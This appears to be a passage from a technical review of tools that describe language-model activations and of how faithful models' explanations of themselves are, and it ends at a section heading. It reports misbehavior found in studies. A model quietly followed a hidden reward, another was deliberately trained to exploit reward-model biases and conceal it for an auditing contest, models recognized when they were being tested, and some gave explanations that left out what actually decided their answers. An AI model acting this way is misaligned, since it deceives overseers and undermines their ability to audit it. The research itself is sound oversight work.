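Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave the direction of the change:

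*h* → *h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the strength, *α*, was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50%, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". In a more direct test, they replaced the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder trained at a different layer.

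Adding a "mouse" direction might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect. The edit did not involve any particular number, so it must have affected something the model used to choose one. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt.

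These experiments test the reconstructor as much as the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that influence the target model. This is good evidence that a description has some connection to the model's computation, but it does not confirm the other statements in the same description.

### Tracing odd behavior to its source

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each answered in a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language that the model would later use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

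The model seemed to be treating the user as a foreign speaker on very weak evidence. The researchers suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The case is persuasive because the descriptions suggested a specific cause that the researchers could check without the verbalizer.

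In another case, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers confirmed this with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly internal features influence an output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to estimate how often a model recognizes that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but fewer than 1% of real conversations on the company's website.

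Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognized a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect recognition. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic lowered the rate of flagged responses or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations. As expected, the rate rose when the activations were pushed toward a direction associated with testing and fell when they were pushed away from it. These checks support comparisons between conditions, but not the percentages themselves, which depend on an arbitrary rule that flags a response if any of 50 tokens qualifies. In one test, the model's output explicitly mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did.

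### An auditing contest

The most demanding test used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included synthetic documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. One alleged bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor, also a language model, succeeded if it discovered that the strange habits came from what the model had learned about these biases.

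Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for reading activations. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the descriptions then referred to "known reward model biases". The autoencoder's training text did not include the documents about the invented paper.

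The advantage is real but limited:

- Even with an autoencoder, auditors failed at least 85% of the time, and they did not find significantly more of the model's habits.
- An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so a different choice of layer could have hidden the motive.
- When auditors could search only the part of the training data that contained these documents, searching worked well by itself and the autoencoder gave no benefit.
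- The researchers had added a clause to the scoring rules that gave credit for evidence from inside the model. They had a reason, since the earlier rules undervalued such evidence, but the change probably helped auditors with an autoencoder.
- The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its own weights already held some knowledge of the documents.

### Oracles and autoencoders compared

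| | Activation Oracle | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One or more activations and a question | One activation |
| Output | An answer | A description of up to about 500 tokens |
| Learns from | About a million examples with known answers | Summaries at first, then reconstruction error |
| Reported training time | 90 processor-hours for a model with 70 billion weights | About 576 processor-hours for one with 27 billion, after the warm start |

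The training times come from different models and processors, so they are only roughly comparable. Using an autoencoder also takes a lot of computation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations. An oracle's answer to a specific question can be much shorter, though it still takes more computation than a linear probe.

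An oracle is more useful to an investigator who already has a question, because an autoencoder's description may not mention the property of interest. But an investigator would probably not think to ask whether the model had mistaken an English speaker for a Russian, and an autoencoder is more useful when they don't yet know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" to a question about it, because the question suggests a plausible answer. In their tests, rewording a question could change an oracle's score by ten percentage points.

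Fine-tuning a trained verbalizer to answer questions combines the two methods. The resulting oracles did better than ones trained on questions alone, but oracles that had first learned to reproduce the preceding text were often about as good and took less compute to train. More reinforcement learning did not consistently help, so the compute-intensive part of autoencoder training is hard to justify for someone who only wants an oracle.

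Both methods let a large language model write freely about a vector, and a reader can't see which part of the vector led to which statement. In Predictive Concept Decoders, developed by Huang and colleagues, the answering model works from a small set of learned concepts extracted from the activation, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. A reader who doubts an answer can inspect the concepts behind it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) keeps the free text but splits the work into two stages. The first stage produces a description without access to any question, so the question can't hint at what the description should include, though the language model can still add claims of its own.

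## False and borrowed claims in descriptions of activations

Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model that reads whole applications. A verbalizer receives the activation just before one decision and writes, "Self-employed baker with collateral; approving because she has never defaulted." If the applicant is really a teacher, "baker" is a confabulation. Even if the collateral is real, the verbalizer may have recovered it from the wording of the application, which the loan officer has already read, or added it because most approved applicants have some. And even if the description fits this applicant's activation better than any other applicant's, it may give the wrong reason for the approval. A description can have some of these faults without the others, so each needs its own test.

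### How many of the claims are true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that their autoencoders often got the subject of a text right but the details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for themes and repeated claims, and relied little on single statements.

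*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, so the training reward should gradually favor true claims and make false ones rarer. But the trend was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

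*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for openly available models made unsupported claims. Another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into separate claims and compared each claim with the text that the target model had read up to that point. A claim counted as supported if the text stated or implied it. The study excluded claims about what the text would say next and about the target model's hidden computation, because the text read so far could not confirm or refute them.

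The same judge model then answered questions about the text using only the description. Some questions were about the text's topic, tense or language, and for others the judge had to pick the real continuation from ten options.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text answered correctly | Real continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
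| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

One example shows how a mostly unsupported description can still be informative. The text gives a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives three incorrect real names, but a reader would still learn that the passage is about someone's real name. That is enough to answer many questions about the text, though not to identify the name.

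Lek and colleagues also used a harder test, in which two similar texts had different answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share nearly all their words, but only a specific description reveals who lent the book. The researchers compared the probability the judge gave to the right answer after reading the right description with the probability it gave after reading the similar text's description. The gap roughly doubled early in training, from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 (a nat is about 1.4 bits), mainly because the similar text's description became more misleading. The benefit of the right description over no description rose by less, from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49.

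The figures for unsupported claims may overcount errors, because the test measures agreement with the text, and a claim the text doesn't support may still correctly describe the activation. In the earlier case where Opus 4.6 seemed to mistake an English speaker for a Russian, a description that mentioned a Russian speaker would count as unsupported, although it correctly identified something in the activation. Invented surnames are unlikely to be correct in this way. The figures also depend on a single automated judge.

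Lek and colleagues used the original method to train new autoencoders for three target models, and found that unsupported content increased as reconstruction improved. By late in training, the share of claims that were unsupported and their share of the words had risen by up to 11 percentage points since the warm start. The original study, which used different target models and counted differently, found a flat rate instead, but neither study found the expected decline. Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but produced descriptions that differed in plausibility. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a description's claims are true.

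### What the reconstruction reward cannot detect

Lek and colleagues identify a specific weakness in the reward. The reconstructor has to output a single vector, so the best it can do is aim at the average of all the activations that would have received the same description. If every vector has length 1, the lowest expected error for a description *z* is

2 − 2 ‖*μ*(*z*)‖

where *μ*(*z*) is that average. Any information that leaves the average unchanged earns no reward.

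In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). If it points right and the verbalizer writes "right", the average of the directions that fit the description is (1, 0), and the error is zero. Writing "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to (0, 0), the same as all four directions. The lowest expected error is 2 with or without the word, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing "horizontal", even though it is true and informative.

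Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a different task. It receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to work out what the noise was. The noisy copy is

*x* = *a* *h* + *b* *ε*

where *h* is the activation, *ε* is random noise, and *a*² + *b*² = 1. Suppose the activation points right, the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the noisy copy, divided by *a*, is (0.55, 0.5). This point is nearly as close to "up" as to "right". Without a description, the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. With the description "horizontal", the reconstructor can rule out "up", so the best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0) and the error falls below 0.01. The description now earns a reward.

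One noise level would not be enough. If there is hardly any noise, the reconstructor can read the activation directly and does not need the description. If there is only noise, it can do no better than guess the average, as before. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of levels:

reward = −½ ∫ E ‖*ε* − *ε̂*‖² d*λ*, from *λ* = −8 to *λ* = 8

Here *ε̂* is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and *λ* = log(*a*²/*b*²) is high when the signal is strong. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" scores about log 2 nats, or one bit, higher than an uninformative description. One bit is the information gained by narrowing four equally likely options to two.

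The table shows the share of claims that the text did not support:

| Target model | Released autoencoder | Original method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as those from the retrained originals for answering questions about the text, with differences of less than one percentage point. For predicting whether a target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, they were slightly worse with two of the three models and slightly better with the third, Gemma.

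Even so, at least three claims in five remained unsupported. Flow-NLA mostly kept the rate of unsupported claims from rising above its level at the end of the warm start, so most of the problem must begin during the warm start. A likely reason is that the warm start trains the verbalizer to imitate summaries by a language model that has read the whole passage. These summaries contain names and other details that a single activation may not hold, so a verbalizer that learns to write this way has to get any that are missing from another source.

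The four-direction argument shows that the old reward can fail to count true information, but it doesn't explain why false details appear. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could still favor unsupported wording, and that other differences between the training runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

### Knowledge borrowed from the input or the verbalizer

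A true claim may also have little to do with what the target model computed. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if it can be found in a model's internal states but not by ordinary prompting. They tested two kinds of verbalizer, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, as in *LatentQA*, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into the prompt of a language model without that training.

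Earlier studies had tested verbalizers on questions such as which currency a country uses. The target model reads text that mentions the country, and the verbalizer has to name the currency from the activations. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the language model, along with the text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 as both target and verbalizer, the copy scored 64% on average, the fine-tuned verbalizer 64% and Patchscopes 38%. With a Ministral model, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%. Because the text was enough to reach 64%, the verbalizer's score alone is not evidence that it had access to the target model's knowledge.

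A second control tested whether the verbalizer could have recovered the input text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations of all its tokens, then had an ordinary language model answer the questions from this reconstruction. The language model also averaged about 64%. This does not prove that verbalizers answer by recovering the text, but it shows that a high score on these questions cannot rule that out.

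To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, the researchers invented people and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. They then asked the verbalizer for each person's country and favorite food, drink, music, sport and board game. In one version of the data, the answers matched what one might guess from the person's name. Another version shuffled the answers among the people, and a third used answers that do not exist in the real world. The table gives the range over the six questions for the fine-tuned verbalizer:

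| Facts that the target model had learned | Facts that the verbalizer had learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for the person's name | None | 1–72% |
| Shuffled | None | 0–8% |
| Invented | None | 0% |
| None | Invented | 12–45% |

The verbalizer did well only when it could guess the answers. When the target model had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

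The last row is the clearest evidence of borrowing. The target model had never seen the invented facts, so a verbalizer that only translated its activations would have scored zero. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because the verbalizer's training data had at most ten possible answers to each question. But those answers were invented too, so the verbalizer can only have learned them in its own training.

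These experiments used methods older than Activation Oracles and models with about 8 billion weights. In a similar test by Karvonen and colleagues, the oracles recovered a few facts that only the target model had learned.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes the same two sources of borrowed knowledge in the oracles released for Qwen3 models. Most of an oracle's training examples require it to produce the words near an activation, so it can often answer a question by paraphrasing nearby text. The paper calls this *text inversion*. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer without using the activation.

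The paper reports three tasks in which recovering nearby text could not help:

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the answer to a problem before the target model had written any of it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- **Hidden influence.** The target model had changed its answer to suit the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning that the user had not influenced.
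- **Missing information.** The target model worked on a logic puzzle that lacked a necessary fact. The oracle could not identify what was confusing it.

The oracles performed at or near chance on all three. They did better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords close to the activation. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracles answered mostly from their own knowledge. They showed some ability on tasks closer to their training, such as choosing among several plausible reasons or noticing a slight artificial change to the activations before it affected the text. The paper describes the limitations as fixable and recommends that every future evaluation include tasks that text inversion cannot solve and a run without activations.

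Autoencoders can also borrow from the input text, and can get most of their reconstruction score by copying it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quoted sentences from the input word for word, although most of their content was not quotation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a version whose verbalizer received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the usual version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 64% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 80% with the descriptions.

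The same researchers provide the best evidence that descriptions can go beyond what the target model reports from the text. They collected blog posts, book extracts and essays by learners of English, and asked Qwen3-8B for the blogger's age group, the period in which the book was written, or the essay writer's native language. They had removed texts that gave away the answer. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

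This passes the control that the older benchmarks failed. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, inferred the same facts far more accurately from the text alone. So the descriptions contained facts that could be inferred from the text, even though Qwen3-8B could not report them. An auditor with access to a stronger model might do better to show it the text.

### Identifying an activation is not explaining it

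Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction would be the wrong test even if every claim about the text were true. They imagine a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, in which case the second adds nothing to the score. Deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

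Unlike a reconstruction score, an intervention tests a prediction based on the explanation. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas that was active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not been using the Texas feature to find the capital, its answer would probably not have changed in this way.

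One objection is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run interventions. For instance, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, which shifted the model toward odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the choice of number, but reply that the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score, and that the activation might represent the task's instructions instead of a belief about rewards. They argue persuasively about what can be concluded from the score, but they do not show how often descriptions give false reasons.

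*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a related prediction on the autoencoder released for Qwen2.5-7B. It treated the verbalizer's description of a conversation as the true one and compared it with up to eight rivals. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and a description scored higher if its vector was closer in direction to the real activation.

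Some rival descriptions were of other conversations. Others were copies of the original in which another language model had changed one, two or four claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Of these copies, the main results include only those that an automated judge classified as changed in meaning. A last group had one word swapped mechanically, which did not necessarily make any claim false.

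| Rival descriptions | Comparisons won by the original |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of other conversations | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The original with one false claim | 60.2% |
| The original with one, two or four false claims | 56.4–64.4% |
| The original with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0–50.9% |

Chance is 50%, and the 95% interval for one false claim runs from 47% to 73%. So the reconstructor always matched a description to the right conversation, but barely distinguished true descriptions from slightly false ones. Chalnev's earlier test, which matched reconstructed activations to their originals, also measured identification, so it doesn't show whether a reconstructor can distinguish a true description from a slightly false one.

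The geometry of the vectors explains why small falsehoods cost so little. The reconstruction from the original description already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras' theorem, which is accurate enough at this scale, the new error is about

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The false claim therefore added about 0.06 degrees to the reconstructor's error, while a description of another conversation added almost 24. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much as the false claim, which barely changed the wording.

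This does not mean that the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code. In a separate measurement, having an outside model paraphrase a description typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of another conversation did. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so the reconstructor depended more on word order than on the exact choice of words.

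The experiment assumes that the original description is true, which is a serious weakness. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the checked claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder lacked support. If the rival description replaced one false claim with another, the reconstructor had no basis for favoring either. This would push the result toward 50% even for a reconstructor that was good at distinguishing true claims from false ones. On the other hand, the reconstructor had the real activation to compare against, which a human reader never has. The study is also a draft based on one autoencoder, and its comparisons with rival descriptions used at most 40 conversations. The tests covered only claims that could be checked against the conversation, which excludes claims such as "the model is planning to refuse".

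Denamganaï proposes training autoencoders to prefer a true description to closely matched false ones, which the present reward never requires.

### Training for accurate claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct solution, which was to reward accurate claims. They first trained an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 rounds. For another 50 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the preceding text and with four possible continuations, and gave it a score *s* from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The new reward was

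−(reconstruction error) + *β* (*s* − 5)/4

with *β* = 0.0213, which made the accuracy score responsible for about half of the variation in the reward.

Bazzani and Mossing report that this substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. The autoencoder became less sensitive to concepts the researchers added to the activations, but its other abilities did not clearly get worse.

An earlier attempt to use the accuracy score throughout training had worked less well. One text announced a Korean-language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The usual autoencoder named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago instead of Cornell. The autoencoder trained with the score throughout described an academic event "likely" in a university setting, which is true but less informative. Under the shorter schedule, a vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

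Opus 4.8 judged accuracy both during training and in the final test, so part of the improvement may reflect that judge's tendencies. More importantly, it was instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state. This training discourages a verbalizer from inventing universities but does not directly discourage it from inventing motives. Lek and colleagues also warn that supervision from the text could bias descriptions away from information that only the activations contain.

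In their improved version, Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of earlier positions, though the reconstructor still rebuilds the activation from only one layer. Some secret words had been easier to recover from early layers, and the version with many layers named them more reliably. It also detected more of the concepts the researchers had added at an early layer. The weighted average helped with the historical period of books and made little difference elsewhere.

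None of these changes clearly helped with the test that comes closest to explaining a decision. Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it chose the marked answer, the researchers removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to infer the cause from the description. Scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training and then levelled off. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under different conditions, and cite similar results from CHIVE, a test that uses edited prompts.

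Early in training, the descriptions got better at naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem or the historical period of a text, but they then got worse at this while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers think that details useful for reconstruction gradually displaced those useful to an auditor. A builder should therefore test several stages of training rather than just keep the one with the best reconstruction score.

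They also averaged the activations of neighboring tokens so that describing long texts would take less compute. The best number of tokens to average depended on the information sought. When Qwen3-8B had invented a result because a tool was broken, averaging over the invented passage made the invention easier to detect, as long as the average did not extend beyond the passage. Information about a secret word appeared mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging diluted it.

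### Rules for reading a description

1. **Check the details that the text can settle.** Compare names, numbers and quotations with the input. Wrong details do not refute the general theme, but they are a reason to distrust other details in the same description that nobody can check.
2. **Look for repetition, then check that it is specific to the input.** Generate several descriptions, including some from neighboring tokens, and note what recurs. Then describe some unrelated inputs. If the claim appears there too, it is probably a habit of the verbalizer, like the numbers that the oracle gave for every arithmetic problem.
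3. **Repeat the question without the activation.** Ask a strong language model the same question with only the text, and ask the verbalizer with no activation at all. If either gives the same answer, the description is not evidence of anything hidden in the target model.
4. **Test the verbalizer on planted facts.** Train a copy of the target model on invented facts that the verbalizer has not seen, and find out how many the verbalizer recovers.
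5. **Do not treat an omission as evidence.** A description may leave out something that the activation contains, and another layer or token may reveal it. A description that does not mention deception is no proof of honesty.
6. **Test a stated reason by changing it.** The loan officer who reads "approving because she has never defaulted" can add a default to the application and run the model again. If the model still approves her, the clean record was not necessary for the approval, however well the description fits the activation.

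## Training a model to explain its own behaviour

A loan officer could also ask the language model why it approved the applicant. This requires neither a second network nor access to activations, but the answer can be as unfaithful as any other explanation. Researchers have therefore begun to train models on questions about themselves whose answers can be checked by experiment.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

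Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model answers B with the hint but not without it, the hint decided the answer, and a faithful explanation must mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues found that models seldom mentioned the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, also often leave out hints that determined their answers.

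Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, repeated the test on two newer models with their reasoning mode switched off. They asked each model to explain its answer in cases where the hint had clearly changed it. On exam questions, Qwen3-8B's explanations mentioned the hint 9% of the time, and those of the much larger Qwen3.5-397B mentioned it 38% of the time. When the hint was the user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute, the figures were 1% and 0%.

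A model's reasoning can also omit causes that researchers did not plant. Given a list of 14 television shows, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* for a story in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Changing the prompt does not reliably make a model's explanations more faithful. A *counterfactual self-explanation* is an edit that a model proposes to its own input, meant to change its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested a prompt that made models identify the important words before editing. The edits became smaller and more like those a person would make, but less faithful to the model's behaviour.

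### Evidence in favor of self-explanations

A self-explanation can omit a hint and still tell an observer something about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models act as observers. Each saw a model's answer about one record, such as a heart patient's, and predicted its answer about a real record that differed in at most two features. The observers did this with and without the model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

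gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or one third. All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The explanations raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

The gain depended heavily on the task, averaging 42.8% for diabetes records but 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

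Some of these failures are unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on odd behavior in ordinary conversations and found that untrained models' explanations did not help observers. Both results can be right, because a heart patient's record has only a handful of named features. An explanation that mentions the patient's age therefore lets observers make many predictions, while a long conversation contains far more possible causes of odd behavior.

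### Three kinds of question with known answers

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers on three kinds of question about a target model:

- **What does this feature represent?** The explainer receives a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, inserted into its prompt like a token. The right answer is an existing label that an automated method had written from example texts.
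- **What happens if part of an activation changes?** The target model completes "Paris is the capital of", choosing from a short list of options. The researchers replace one token's activation, over a block of layers, with its counterpart from "Rome is the capital of". They record whether the answer changes and what it becomes.
- **What happens if a hint disappears?** The researchers ask an exam question with and without a hint and record both answers.

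The explainer was a separate copy of the target model, trained while the target stayed fixed, so "explaining itself" here means the explainer started with the target's weights. A different model, trained on the same questions, served as a comparison. In the table, the feature scores are a language model's ratings of similarity to the existing label, scaled to 100. The other scores are percentages of answers that were exactly right.

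| Question | Target model | Trained copy of the target | Different model, trained | Target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Activation change | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Activation change | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Training made a large difference. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but the answer changed in about half of all cases.

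The copy also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen3-8B.

The feature scores are the least trustworthy of the three because the labels are unreliable. A person checked 100 descriptions that the automatic rating had scored zero, and attributed about 27 to plain mistakes by the explainer and more than 40 to faulty labels. The other two kinds of question avoid this problem because the right answer is whatever the target model did.

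### What else could explain the gap

Li and colleagues attribute the copy's advantage partly to *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use information about its own internals that other models lack. The scores are consistent with this, but the explainer could also achieve them without inspecting anything.

Much of a model's advantage in describing its own features seems to come from having compatible vectors. Llama-3-8B is not the target model, but its activations are very similar to the target's, and it scored 77.0, as high as a copy of the target. The larger Llama-3.1-70B needs a converter because its vectors have a different length. It scored 63.9 with a converter that started from random values and 74.1 with one that had first learned to match the two models' activations. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored higher than a copy of the target, 57.1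 to 43.5.

A copy of the target can predict what the target would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, because it started with the same knowledge and makes many of the same mistakes. A different model has to learn which questions the target gets wrong. Similarly, a copy of the bank's loan model could predict what the bank would decide without the collateral by processing the application without it. The copy wouldn't need a record of how the first decision was made.

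One of the paper's control experiments supports the same conclusion. When the researchers withheld the replacement activation from the copy of Qwen3-8B, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9. It still beat the other model, which had the activation and scored 54.1.

Other comparisons give mixed results. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations produced larger gains in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points out of total gains of 30% to 36%, so an outside model could supply most of the benefit. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-explanation when they trained Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about themselves or about each other. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the target's general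 habits, which takes longer on varied data than on hints.

### Finding causes by editing the prompt

Hints test one planted cause at a time. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find odd behavior that nobody planted and to test what causes it:

1. **Sample.** Collect 30 responses from the target model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
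2. **Screen.** Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, flag unexpected behavior, and write a yes/no question that detects it in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** Have Opus test possible causes with about 10 to 15 edited prompts. For each edit, collect 30 new responses and have another model answer the yes/no question for every one.
4. **Verify.** Have a judge model rate how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and discard weak cases.

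An investigation of this kind costs about $1.90 in fees for Opus.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script. It contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including *max* and then adds *min*. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator then tried different edits:

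| Prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added that explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

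The names clearly caused most of the errors. The table also rules out the surrounding script as a cause and shows that the two names together caused many more errors than either one alone.

The investigator also claimed in the report that the names had overridden Gemma's own correct reasoning, but none of the edits tested what happened inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behavior that edits can test, not as an account of internal computation. They use only the measured effects of the edits as right answers in their tests and do not assume that the written reports are correct.

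### Activation tools did not improve predictions

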